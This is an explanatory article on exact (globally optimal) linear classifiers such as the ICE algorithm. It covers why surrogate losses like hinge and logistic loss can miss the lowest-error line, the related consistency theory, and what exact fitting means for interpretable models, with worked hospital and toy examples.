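# Globally Optimal Linear Classifiers: Their Accuracy and What It Means for Interpretability

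## The argument and the terms it uses

A linear classifier sorts cases into two classes. It multiplies each feature of a case by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Statisticians have fitted such rules since at least 1936, when linear discriminant analysis was introduced. Linear classifiers have a reputation for being easy to read but not very accurate. In *An efficient, provably exact, practical algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification*, the University of Birmingham computer scientists He, Rahman and Little (2023) presented incremental cell enumeration (ICE), an algorithm that finds the linear classifier with the fewest possible errors on a given set of data. The usual methods do not guarantee this. According to the researchers, the results showed that "contrary to widely held belief, simple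 linear models can also be accurate".

Decisions that affect people's lives motivated the work by He and colleagues. They note that complex models nobody can read have wrongly denied prisoners parole and classed heavily polluted air as safe to breathe. In such settings, people want both the best possible prediction and an explanation of how the model reached it. If a simple weighted sum could provide both, one common reason for using an unreadable model would disappear.

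### A small example

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge. For each patient, it knows the number of earlier admissions, x₁, and the number of regular medicines, x₂. These are the two features, so D, the number of features, is 2. The hospital has records of eight past patients, so N, the number of data points, is 8. One candidate rule adds x₁ and x₂, subtracts five, and predicts a return if the result is positive.

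| Patient | Admissions (x₁) | Medicines (x₂) | Returned? | Score (x₁ + x₂ − 5) | Error | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | no | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | no | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | no | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | yes | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | yes | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | yes | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | yes | −2 | 1 | 3 |

On a graph with admissions on the horizontal axis and medicines on the vertical axis, the points where the score is zero form a straight line, and the rule predicts a return for every patient above it. Such a boundary is called a hyperplane, whatever the number of features. It is a point with one feature, a line with two, and a plane with three.

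The 0-1 loss is the number of cases a rule gets wrong, counting 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. This rule's 0-1 loss is 1, so its training accuracy, the share of correct predictions on the data used for fitting, is 87.5%. No straight line does better. Patient 8 is exactly halfway between patients 1 and 3, neither of whom returned, so any line that has those two on one side has patient 8 there too. A line that gets patient 8 right must therefore get patient 1 or patient 3 wrong. The rule is thus an exact linear classifier (also called "globally optimal" in the literature), meaning one proven to have the lowest possible 0-1 loss on the training data.

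Eight patients can be handled by eye, but several hundred cases with five features need a computer, and the 0-1 loss is hard for a computer to minimise. A small shift of the line usually changes no prediction. The error count therefore stays flat and then jumps, so methods that rely on the slope of the loss don't work. Standard methods instead minimise a surrogate loss, an easier function used in place of the 0-1 loss. The support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − l·s), where s is the score and l is +1 for a patient who returned and −1 for one who did not. It is zero for anyone on the correct side with a score at least 1 away from zero, and it grows steadily as the score moves from there towards the wrong side. For patient 8 it is 1 + 2 = 3. Logistic regression (LR) uses a similar but smooth function, ln(1 + e^(−l·s)), which is about 2.13 for patient 8 and slightly above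 zero for patients 5 to 7.

Moving the line a little closer to patient 8 lowers either loss for that patient, even while the prediction stays wrong. Minimising the total loss can therefore produce a line that makes more errors than necessary. A method is approximate if it produces a linear classifier without guaranteeing the lowest 0-1 loss. The SVM and logistic regression are both approximate, as is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which places the line using the averages and spread of the two classes.

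The examples so far concern patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on data not used for fitting, and it can differ from training accuracy even for exact classifiers. A second rule ignores medicines and predicts a return for anyone with more than 2.5 earlier admissions. It also gets only patient 8 wrong, so it is as exact as the first. Suppose four new patients arrive. Two of them return, one with three admissions and three medicines and one with four of each. The other two do not return, one with two admissions and four medicines and one with no admissions and two medicines. The rule that adds the two numbers wrongly predicts a return for the patient with two admissions and four medicines, so its test accuracy is 75%. The rule that uses only admissions gets all four right, although the original eight records gave no reason to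 prefer it.

Both rules fit in a sentence, and a nurse could apply either without a computer. That makes them interpretable models, meaning that a person can follow how they reach their answers without a second model to explain them. A black box is a model that people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps its workings secret. A neural network with millions of weights is the standard example, but a linear classifier with an unpublished formula is also a black box.

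### The five premises

He and colleagues do not number the steps of their case. Set out in full, it has five.

1. **Standard methods miss the best linear classifier.** Abdulrhman Alanazi (2023), in *Optimal 0−1 loss classification in linear, overlapping and interpolation settings*, a doctoral thesis from the same university, puts the reason compactly: the loss that researchers minimise during fitting differs from the loss by which they judge the result, and the mismatch is an extra source of error. The thesis also marks a limit. Where some hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly, minimising the hinge loss does reach the lowest 0-1 loss. The premise is about classes that overlap, as patient 8 makes them do in the hospital.

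2. **The best one can be computed.** This is far from obvious. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. ICE gets round this to a degree: its worst-case running time is polynomial in the number of data points so long as the number of features stays fixed.

3. **Its advantage holds on new data.** He and colleagues appeal to a theorem of statistical learning theory. If new cases come from the same source as the training data, then with high probability the error rate of a linear classifier on them is at most its training error rate plus an allowance that depends on N and D. The fewest training errors give the lowest ceiling. A rival with a higher ceiling may still make fewer errors in fact, and many people suspect that exact fitting follows the accidents of a sample too closely.

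4. **It is then accurate enough to compete with complex models.** The "widely held belief" is that readable models pay for their simplicity in errors. To overturn it, a linear classifier has to come close to the random forests and neural networks that people would otherwise use.

5. **People can understand it.** For He and colleagues a linear rule is highly interpretable because its boundary is a simple hyperplane. That is easy to grant for a sum of two whole numbers, and less easy for thirty features with fractional weights, some of them negative.

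If all five hold, complexity is often unnecessary. A hospital that accepted a black box for the sake of accuracy would have given up the chance to check its predictions and gained little or no accuracy.

The argument does not depend equally on all its premises. A hospital that already had an accurate and readable linear model would not need to know whether its fitting was exact. The first three premises matter because they give a reason to doubt the poor reputation of linear models. If earlier comparisons used logistic regression or an SVM, the poor results may be due to the fitting method as well as to the limits of straight lines.

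### Two questions that are easy to run together

The argument about whether linear models can match complex ones depends on two comparisons. The first is between exact and approximate linear classifiers, and the second is between linear classifiers, however they are fitted, and more complex models.

An exact linear classifier has, by definition, the lowest 0-1 loss on the training data of any linear classifier, so an SVM can tie with it but never beat it. He and colleagues predict that ICE always has the lowest classification error, and their experiments bear this out, but a different result would only have revealed a mistake in the proof or the program. The training results are useful for measuring the gap, such as 66 errors against 73 for logistic regression on one set of 306 cases. Whether any of that gap is worth having depends on data not used for fitting.

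How linear classifiers compare with complex models is an open question on both training data and new data, and exact fitting may not help them. For example, if four points sit at the corners of a square, with diagonally opposite corners in the same class and adjacent corners in different ones, the best possible line classifies three of the four correctly. A small decision tree that asks two yes-or-no questions in sequence classifies all four correctly. A better search for lines can't close that gap, because the boundary would still be straight.

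The 2023 experiments addressed only one of these comparisons, testing ICE against three other linear methods: an SVM, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. The sentence about "widely held belief" still holds if it means only that linear models with low error rates exist for some practical problems and that approximate methods may overlook them. The paper's tables do not support the stronger claim that linear models match the accuracy of complex ones.

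A draft of He's doctoral thesis, *Recursive optimization* (2024), tries to supply the missing part of the argument. It calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth" and traces it to machine learning's early uses in advertising and web search, where a single wrong decision does little harm. The draft concedes that very complex models do well on images and similar data. For structured data with meaningful features, it relies on work by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, who found that simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well on properly prepared data. But the simple classifiers in that comparison include logistic regression, an approximate method. If logistic regression already performs about as well as neural networks on such data, the case for interpretable models there is strong without any exact algorithm, and exact fitting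 can add only some further accuracy.

The draft also has a fallback argument that doesn't require linear models to be as accurate as nonlinear ones. It suggests that in science, a linear model that identifies a chemical reaction may be worth more than a nonlinear one that predicts better but teaches nobody anything. That is reasonable for scientific discovery, but harder to apply to a hospital, where the extra errors affect patients.

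*Deep-ICE* (He, Yi Miao and Little, 2025) extends the same approach to small neural networks, with an exact algorithm for networks with two layers. A linear classifier fitted exactly might come closer to the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network, but the gap might widen again if the network were also fitted exactly.

### How the claim has changed

The idea predates ICE. In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014), Berk Ustun and Rudin argued that classifiers which minimise the 0-1 loss are highly accurate and robust to outliers. They added a penalty on the number of features used and held that the result gives the best possible trade-off, because the model gives up accuracy only for a simpler rule and loses none by optimising an imperfect surrogate. On this view, accuracy and readability can still conflict. The 2024 draft goes further and treats the trade-off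 itself as a misconception.

The finished thesis, *Recursive optimization* (He, 2025), makes a bolder prediction, that some of its algorithms "will revolutionize the field of interpretable machine learning". The reason given is that earlier research had shown exact algorithms to be effective even on simplified problems, and the new ones cover more problems and run faster. Others still dispute the belief in a trade-off without relying on ICE. A Duke dissertation, *Sparse and Accurate Models Towards Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), calls that belief a "persistent misconception" that has given readable models second-class status and confined them mostly to simple classification tasks.

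The ICE paper moved the other way. He and Little presented the current version, *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They kept the interpretability motive in the introduction, but in the closing discussion they replaced the remark about simple linear models with an emphasis on how well exact solutions generalise to unseen data. The abstract does not mention interpretability. It reports the best possible training accuracy on small data sets and higher test accuracy than other linear methods on most data sets. It also states that the running time is exponential in the number of features, whereas the 2023 abstract mentioned only polynomial time. The new wording does not withdraw the older claim to have overthrown a common belief, but the claim of higher test accuracy is narrower and much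 easier to check.

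## Why standard methods can miss the best linear classifier

Exact fitting can help only where ordinary fitting leaves avoidable errors. Whether ordinary fitting leaves such errors depends on how its loss treats cases on the wrong side of the boundary. Every loss discussed here is a function of the margin m = l·s, which is the score s with its sign reversed for negative cases. The prediction is right if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative, and the margin's size is the score's distance from zero. Nguyen and Sanner (2013), in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, list four common losses in this form.

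| Loss | Formula | m = 3 | m = 1 | m = −1 | m = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 10.00 |
| Squared | ½(m − 1)² | 2 | 0 | 2 | 60.5 |

The 0-1 loss is the same for every misclassified point, however far its score is on the wrong side of the decision threshold. The hinge and logistic losses keep growing as the score moves further to the wrong side, and the squared loss grows faster. The squared loss also penalises correct predictions whose margin is above 1, which makes it an odd choice for classification.

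Gradient descent, the usual way to fit a model, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The 0-1 loss is flat except at its jump, so it has no such direction. The other three losses are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below the curve. When the score is linear, the total loss is also convex in the weights, so if gradient descent reaches a point where no nearby weights give a lower loss, it has found the overall minimum.

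### Seven points on a line

Suppose a dataset has one feature and seven cases, with negatives at 0, 1, 2 and 20 and positives at 3, 4 and 5. A classifier that predicts positive above a threshold between 2 and 3 gets only the point at 20 wrong. No linear classifier gets all seven right, since the positives have negatives on both sides. Thresholds of 3.5, 3.4 and 3.1 all make two errors, because the 0-1 loss is flat between data points. The count drops to one only when the threshold moves below 3.

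The next table compares two scores under the hinge loss. The score 2x − 5 puts the threshold at 2.5. The other score is always −1, so it classifies every case as negative.

| Position | Class | Hinge loss with s = 2x − 5 | Hinge loss with s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | negative | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | negative | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | negative | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | positive | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | positive | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | positive | 0 | 2 |
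| 20 | negative | 36 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **36** | **6** |
| **Errors** | | **1** | **3** |

The point at 20 causes the whole difference. A score steep enough to separate 2 from 3 keeps rising and reaches 35 at 20, which is on the wrong side. A gentler slope reduces that penalty, but not enough to make the correct threshold minimize the total loss. Write the score as w(x − t), with t between 2 and 3. At w = 0, each of the seven points has a loss of 1, for a total of 7. Raising w slightly above zero adds w(11 − t), which is at least 8w, and because the total is convex in w, it keeps increasing as w grows. Every score with its threshold in the right place therefore has a total above 7.

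No other linear score has a total hinge loss below 6. Each point's hinge loss is at least 1 − m and never negative, so multiplying each point's 1 − m by a weight between 0 and 1 and adding the results gives a lower limit on the total loss. Here the weights are 1 for every positive and for the negatives at 1 and 2, 0.55 for the point at 0, and 0.45 for the point at 20. With these weights, the slope and the constant cancel, and the sum is exactly 6 for every possible line. The constant score of −1 reaches that limit, so it minimises the hinge loss, even though it makes three errors where one was possible.

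Logistic regression does no better on these points. Its fitted score is about −0.063 − 0.047x, and least squares, which minimises the squared loss, gives about −0.036 − 0.021x. Both scores slope the wrong way and classify all seven cases as negative. Without the point at 20, the score 2x − 5 would have a hinge loss of zero. With that point anywhere beyond 9, minimising the hinge loss still classifies every case as negative. The threshold at 2.5 has a 0-1 loss of 1 wherever the stray point lies above it. Support vector machines normally add a penalty on large weights, but the penalty doesn't change the result here because the weight is already zero.

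Nguyen and Sanner illustrated the same problem in two dimensions. They generated 300 points in two classes, 10% of them outliers, and fitted a line with each of three methods: least squares, logistic regression and an SVM. The outliers tilted all three lines, and each misclassified at least 61 points (about 20%), while the best line misclassified 39 (13%). Because the example was built to show this effect, it demonstrates that the gap can be large but is little evidence of how often large gaps occur in real data.

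Another remedy is to cap the loss from any one case. Zhao, Mammadov and Yearwood, in *From Convex to Nonconvex*, argued that outliers can dominate the boundary under convex losses because the loss on a single case has no upper limit. They proposed a smooth loss that is 0 for margins above 1, 1 for margins below −1, and ¼m³ − ¾m + ½ for a margin m in between. On the seven points, its total is 1 for the score 2x − 5 and 3 for the constant, so the right threshold has the lower loss. But a bounded loss of this kind isn't convex, so a descent method may stop at a poor local minimum. Zhao and colleagues therefore started theirs from a hinge-loss solution.

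### Why the standard guarantee does not apply

A well-known theorem supports the use of surrogates and at first seems to contradict the example. A surrogate is consistent if driving its expected value to the minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when this happens by looking at one set of feature values at a time. Suppose that 70% of patients with exactly the same record return to hospital. If they all get the score a, the expected hinge loss is 0.7·max(0, 1 − a) + 0.3·max(0, 1 + a). This is lowest at a = 1, which predicts the more likely outcome, a return. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if its best score has the right sign for every probability other than one half. A convex loss meets this condition exactly when it is differentiable at m = 0 and its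 slope there is negative. The hinge, logistic and squared losses all meet it.

They also measured how much a small shortfall in the surrogate can matter. Let R be the error rate of a rule and R* the lowest error rate of any rule whatever, and let R_φ and R_φ* be the same quantities for the surrogate. Then

ψ(R − R*) ≤ R_φ − R_φ*,

where the function ψ depends on the loss. For the hinge loss ψ(θ) = θ, so a rule within 0.01 of the lowest hinge loss is within 0.01 of the lowest error rate. For a squared loss cut off at margins above 1, ψ(θ) = θ², and the same shortfall allows an excess error rate of 0.1.

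The theorem is true, but its proof assumes that the score can be any function of the features, so it doesn't apply to models restricted to linear scores. On the seven points, an unrestricted function could be +1 at 3, 4 and 5 and −1 everywhere else, with no hinge loss and no errors. A straight line's value at 20 is determined by its values at 2 and 3, so a line that classifies the crowded middle correctly must make a mistake with a large hinge loss at 20.

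*Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2021) examines whether surrogate losses remain consistent when the classifier is restricted, for example to keep it interpretable. If the restriction only limits which sets of cases a rule may call positive, the hinge loss remains consistent, and it is the only surrogate that does. If the restriction also limits the shape of the score, even the hinge loss has no general guarantee of consistency. In the seven-point example, if the score could jump from −1 to +1 at a threshold, each error would have a hinge loss of 2 and each correct prediction a loss of 0. Minimising the hinge loss over such steps is therefore the same as minimising errors, and it is just as hard for hyperplanes in many dimensions. Requiring a linear score makes the problem easy to compute, but the hinge loss is then no longer proportional to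 the number of errors.

### How far the surrogates can fall short

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) showed that, for any convex loss, there are data that some linear classifier gets almost entirely right while the one that minimizes the loss gets almost everything wrong. The construction needs only one feature. A version with 100 cases has 45 positives at 0.05, 45 negatives at −0.05, 5 positives at −1 and 5 negatives at +1. Calling everything above zero positive makes 10 errors. The hinge loss is lowest for the score −x, which reverses every prediction and makes 90 errors. The 90 cases near zero then have margins of only −0.05, so misclassifying them raises the loss only slightly, and the 10 distant cases determine the direction.

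Convex losses have better guarantees when a good linear classifier also leaves a gap around its boundary. Ben-David and colleagues scaled the features to lie within distance 1 of the origin and assumed that some score, with a weight vector of length at most B, has margins of at least 1 on all but a share ν of the cases. Minimising the hinge loss then gives an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν. If B = 9 and ν = 1%, this limit is 10%. No convex loss can improve on this kind of guarantee by more than a factor of two, and some are much worse. As the gap narrows and B rises, the limit grows with the square of B for the squared hinge loss and exponentially for the exponential loss. The logistic loss behaves much like the hinge when B is large. On the seven points, however, B is at least 20 and ν is 1/7, so the limit is at least 3, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

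Random label errors, like outliers, can make standard methods miss the best linear classifier. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) shows this with four cases, all labelled positive, that have two features each: one at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. The rule that calls a case positive when its first feature is positive gets all four right. Suppose each label is then flipped with some fixed probability below one half. For any such probability, however small, and any loss in a broad convex family, there is a γ for which the minimiser gets the two cases at (γ, −γ) wrong, which is half of the original data. The flipped copies of (1, 0) increase the loss from relying on the first feature, and the case at (γ, 5γ) then tilts the boundary too far. Limiting the weights or stopping the fitting early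 does not prevent this. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the logistic loss among those the theorem covers. The hinge loss is outside the family because it has a corner.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, dispute the usual reading of that result, that convex losses are at fault. They kept the convex losses and the general fitting procedure but replaced the linear classifier with others, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour rules. On Long and Servedio's data these reach the best possible predictions whatever the noise rate, so Mansour and colleagues blame the linear class. The objection is fair, but someone who wants a linear classifier because people can read it still has to change the loss. Long and Servedio's construction also depends on leaving out the constant term. With a constant, a rule could give all four cases the same positive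 score, and the failure would disappear. Adding a constant can't fix the failure on the 100 cases above, because their rules already include one.

These examples are contrived, so theorists have also studied better-behaved data. They usually describe a linear classifier as a halfspace, the region on one side of a hyperplane, and write opt for the lowest error rate of any halfspace. In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) took normally distributed features and flipped the labels of some points far from the centre. For one such pattern of flips, minimizing any convex surrogate gives an error rate of at least some constant times opt·√log(1/opt). Under distributions with heavier tails the error rate is higher, of the order of opt^(1 − 1/s), where a larger s means a lighter tail. They showed that gradient descent on a smooth,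 S-shaped, non-convex loss gets within a constant factor of opt in all these cases.

Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, constructed a bounded, fairly even distribution on which logistic regression's error rate is at least √opt/(60π), where opt is the error rate of the best linear classifier. This matches the order of an upper limit that others had already proved. If opt falls by a factor of 100, the error rate of logistic regression may fall only by a factor of 10. However, 60π is about 188, so the bound exceeds opt only when opt is below roughly 0.003%, and few practical problems are that clean. The theorem shows how the two error rates scale as opt shrinks, but it doesn't show that logistic regression does badly when the best line makes 10% errors.

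Ji and colleagues also proved more encouraging results. If the density of the data changes smoothly with direction, logistic regression alone gets within a constant or logarithmic factor of opt. Without that condition, adding a second convex step, based on a version of the hinge loss, reaches opt·ln(1/opt) up to a constant. These are strong results for methods that need so little computation, but a constant factor can still allow differences that matter in practice. For example, a 20% error rate is within a factor of two of a 10% error rate, but the difference would matter to a hospital.

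### Guarantees that take the class into account

More recent theory tries to replace the assumption of an unrestricted score. An H-consistency bound compares a classifier with the best in the class H that the method actually searches, such as the linear classifiers. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral thesis at New York University, derives such bounds for linear classifiers and small neural networks. For the hinge loss and linear scores whose constant may be as large as 1, the bound is

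excess error rate ≤ excess hinge loss + M_hinge − M_0-1.

Each excess is measured relative to the best linear classifier for that loss. The two M terms are minimizability gaps. Each gap is the lowest average loss of any single classifier in the class minus the average loss from choosing the best classifier in the class separately for each case.

On the seven points, the lowest average hinge loss is 6/7. Choosing a different line for each point would bring the loss to zero, so M_hinge is 6/7. By the same reasoning, M_0-1 is 1/7. The bound therefore allows even a perfect minimiser of the hinge loss to have an error rate up to 5/7 above the best. The actual excess is 2/7, because the constant rule makes three errors and the best line makes one. The bound is correct but offers almost no protection, because the gap includes the loss that comes from using a single straight line for all the points.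 Zhong describes the gap as something "that we cannot hope to estimate or minimize", so an analyst can't check in advance whether it is small.

When the gaps are zero, the form of the bound depends on the surrogate. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) concerns smooth losses such as the logistic loss, for which the excess error rate can shrink as slowly as the square root of the excess surrogate loss. The relation is linear for the hinge loss, but that loss has a corner, which makes it harder for some optimisers to minimise. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) presents smooth losses that also have a linear relation. With these losses, a small excess surrogate loss gives a tighter limit on the excess error rate than a square-root relation would, but the bound still contains the gap.

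### When nothing is lost

If some hyperplane separates the classes perfectly, minimising the hinge loss finds one, as Alanazi's thesis points out, and so does minimising the logistic loss. A suitable score can bring the total of either loss as close to zero as desired, but a single mistake adds at least 1 to the hinge loss or about 0.69 to the logistic loss. Logistic regression then has no finite solution because the weights grow without limit, but the boundary they define makes no errors. This holds when the penalty on the weights is small or absent, but a heavy penalty can cause errors. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) notes that the gaps also vanish when the class contains a perfect rule. Least squares can still fail on separable data because it penalises correct predictions with large margins. With negatives at 0 and 1 and positives at 2 and 100, its score at 2 is about −0.33, so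 it misclassifies that case as negative.

Overlapping classes are also harmless if the data fit the logistic model, in which the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for some linear score s. For a group of cases with probability p, the logistic loss is lowest at the score ln(p/(1 − p)), which is linear under the model. Logistic regression can therefore represent the best unrestricted score, so the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues applies. As N grows, the fitted boundary approaches the best one that any classifier could have. An exact classifier may still make fewer errors on the training data, but in the limit it cannot be more accurate on new cases. The two methods may approach that limit at different speeds.

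A surrogate loss can miss the best linear classifier even when the best possible boundary is straight, because its success also depends on the probabilities away from the boundary. In Long and Servedio's data, a linear rule makes the best possible predictions even after the labels become noisy, but logistic regression doesn't find it. Every case in the data has the same probability of a positive label, so the ideal score is a constant, which a weighted sum with no constant term can't produce.

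### What the surrogates offer in return

Speed is the main reason to accept these risks. Standard software can minimise a convex loss over large data sets with many features, while exact minimisation of the 0-1 loss is NP-hard in general. Bartlett and colleagues add that, for some very rich classes of models, minimising a suitable surrogate gives an upper bound on the error rate for new data, which minimising the training errors does not. This matters less for linear classifiers with few features, because they are a small class.

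Logistic regression also gives probabilities. A patient with a score of 2 has a predicted probability of about 88% and one with a score of 0.1 has about 52%, and a hospital with few beds may want to treat them differently. Mansour and colleagues call a loss proper if reporting the true probability minimises it. The logistic and squared losses have this property, but the hinge loss does not, because its ideal score is +1 for any probability above one half, whether 51% or 99%. The 0-1 loss depends only on which side of the boundary a point falls, so anyone who needs probabilities from an exact classifier has to estimate them in a further step.

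Finally, surrogates usually give more stable classifiers than minimizing errors directly. Suppose eight cases lie at 1 to 8, with classes no, no, yes, yes, no, no, yes, yes. Thresholds of 2.5 and 6.5 both make two errors, and no other linear classifier makes fewer. Changing the fifth case to yes makes 2.5 the better threshold, while changing the fourth to no instead makes 6.5 better. A single doubtful label can therefore move the error-minimizing threshold past half the cases. Logistic regression puts the threshold at 4.5, and the same two changes move it only to about 3.25 and 5.75. But on the original eight cases its threshold makes four errors, which is twice the minimum and as many as random guessing would make on average.

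## How the best linear classifier can be found exactly

A hyperplane can take infinitely many positions, but most small moves change no prediction. On the seven points of the previous section, every threshold between 2 and 3 gives the same seven predictions, so an exact search needs to try only one threshold in that range. The size of the search depends on the number of labellings, the ways a hyperplane can split the data points into two classes.

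Thomas Cover published a formula for this number in 1965, and He and Little build on it. With N points and D features, the number of labellings is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, D)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points in a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. There are 16 ways to put four points into two classes. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are the ones that group diagonally opposite corners, which no line can do. With one feature the formula reduces to 2N, so the seven points have 14 labellings out of a possible 128. For 306 cases with three features it gives about 9.5 million, whereas the number of conceivable labellings has 93 digits.

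The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane passes through more than D of them. In a plane, for example, no three points can lie on one line. If the points are not in general position, there are fewer labellings, and Cover's count is an upper limit. The formula gives only the number of labellings, but a search also needs a way to list them.

### Why D points are enough

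If a hyperplane passes through none of the data points, we can slide it until it touches one. We can then pivot it on that point until it touches a second, and keep pivoting it on all the points it touches until it passes through D of them. In a plane this takes two points, which fix the line completely. No data point changes sides along the way. *Approximate Maximum Halfspace Discrepancy* (Matheny and Phillips, 2021) describes this rotation in one sentence and treats the search that follows from it as simple.

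The D points on the hyperplane have a score of zero, so their predicted labels are undetermined. If the data are in general position, moving the hyperplane slightly can put each of these points on either side, in any combination, without any other point changing sides. The hyperplane therefore represents 2^D labellings. The best of these labels all D points correctly, so its only errors are among the other N − D points.

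This count can never be lower than the true minimum, because tilting the hyperplane slightly turns it into a real classifier with that many errors. If the sliding starts from the best classifier, the final count is no higher than that classifier's 0-1 loss. The lowest count over all hyperplanes through D data points is therefore exactly the lowest possible 0-1 loss. There are C(N, D) such hyperplanes, or about 4.7 million for 306 cases with three features. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) states more broadly that a hyperplane through D points can reproduce the labelling of any linear classifier, not just the best one.

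In the hospital example, the rule with one error had its boundary at x₁ + x₂ = 5. Lowering the line to x₁ + x₂ = 4 makes it pass through patients 3 and 4. Of the other six patients, only patient 8 is on the wrong side, so the error count is 1. Neither patient 3 nor patient 4 returned to hospital, so raising the line slightly, to 4.1, puts both on the correct side and gives a usable rule.

The theorem holds only if points on the boundary count as correct. Read literally, the 0-1 loss in He and Little's paper counts them as errors, since a score of zero matches neither label. The program He and colleagues published in 2023 explicitly counts them as correct, and the error formula in the later paper does so implicitly.

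### Exchanging points and hyperplanes

He and Little prove the theorem by swapping the roles of points and hyperplanes. With two features, the data point (a, b) becomes the line y = ax − b, and the line y = mx − c becomes the point (m, c). Patient 5, at (4, 3), becomes y = 4x − 3, and Patient 6, at (3, 4), becomes y = 3x − 4. These lines cross at (−1, −7), which represents y = −x + 7, the line through both patients. A data point lies above a classifier's line exactly when the classifier's point lies above the data point's line.

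The data now form a set of lines that cut the plane into regions called cells, and each classifier is a point in one of them. Moving the classifier within a cell changes no predictions, while crossing a line changes the prediction for one data point. With D features, a point where D lines (or hyperplanes, if D is more than two) meet is called a vertex, and it represents a classifier that passes through D data points. Each vertex touches 2^D cells, one for each way of labelling those D points.

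This picture explains three counts from earlier research that seem to disagree. For four points in a plane, Cover's formula gives 14 labellings, Nguyen and Sanner would check C(4, 2) = 6 lines, and researchers working on decision trees counted 2² × 6 = 24 candidates. The six lines are the vertices. The 24 candidates are the cells around every vertex, with many cells counted more than once. There are only 11 different cells, three of them enclosed on all sides. Each cell gives one labelling, with the points above the classifier's line predicted positive. Reversing all the predictions of an open cell gives the labelling of another open cell, but reversing those of an enclosed cell gives a labelling that no cell has. Adding these three reversals to the 11 labellings from the cells makes 14. Optimizing some other measure of quality might require all 14 labellings, but for the 0-1 loss the six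 vertices and their reversals are enough.

The printed proof includes the false claim that a labelling further from the optimal one must have a higher 0-1 loss. The eight cases at the end of the previous section are a counterexample, because the thresholds 2.5 and 6.5 label four of them differently but both make two errors. The theorem still holds because the sliding and tilting argument does not depend on this claim.

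### How ICE searches

ICE turns the theorem into a procedure:

1. Fit an SVM and record its number of errors as the best so far.
2. Sort the data points by the size of their SVM score, ignoring its sign.
3. Read the points one at a time, adding each new point to the smaller combinations already in memory.
4. For every combination that reaches D points, solve for the hyperplane through them.
5. Count the errors l among the other points, and keep the hyperplane if it does at least as well as the best so far.
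6. Work out the errors of the reversed hyperplane, which predicts the opposite class on each side, as N − l − D, and keep that one if it does at least as well.
7. Discard the completed combinations and read the next point.

Suppose there are two features and four points a, b, c and d. After reading a and b, the program forms the pair ab. Reading c adds ac and bc, and reading d adds ad, bd and cd. The program keeps the single points in memory because it needs them to form later pairs, but it can discard each pair as soon as it has tested the line that pair defines.

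Finding the hyperplane means solving D equations. For patients 3 and 4, at (1, 3) and (2, 2), the 2023 program would solve w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and 2w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. This gives w₁ = w₂ = ¼, which is the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 again. Fixing the right-hand side at 1 rules out any hyperplane through the origin. Patients 1 and 4, at (1, 1) and (2, 2), lie on a line through the origin, so their equations, w₁ + w₂ = 1 and 2w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, contradict each other. Nguyen and Sanner, who fix the constant in a similar way, considered such a case highly unlikely in practice, though it is more likely when the features are small whole numbers. Shifting all the data by a suitable amount avoids the problem.

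The formula in step 6 gives the reversed hyperplane's errors without a second count. Reversing a hyperplane swaps right and wrong predictions for the N − D points off the boundary, so l errors among them become N − D − l. The D points on the boundary can still take their correct labels. For the line through patients 3 and 4, the reversed rule makes 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 errors.

For the seven points, D is 1, so each hyperplane is a threshold at a single data point. The negatives are at 0, 1, 2 and 20, and the positives are at 3, 4 and 5. As the previous section showed, minimising the hinge loss classifies every point as negative, so ICE would start from three errors. All the scores are then equal, so sorting by them has no effect.

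| Threshold at | Errors if positive above (l) | Errors if positive below (7 − l − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
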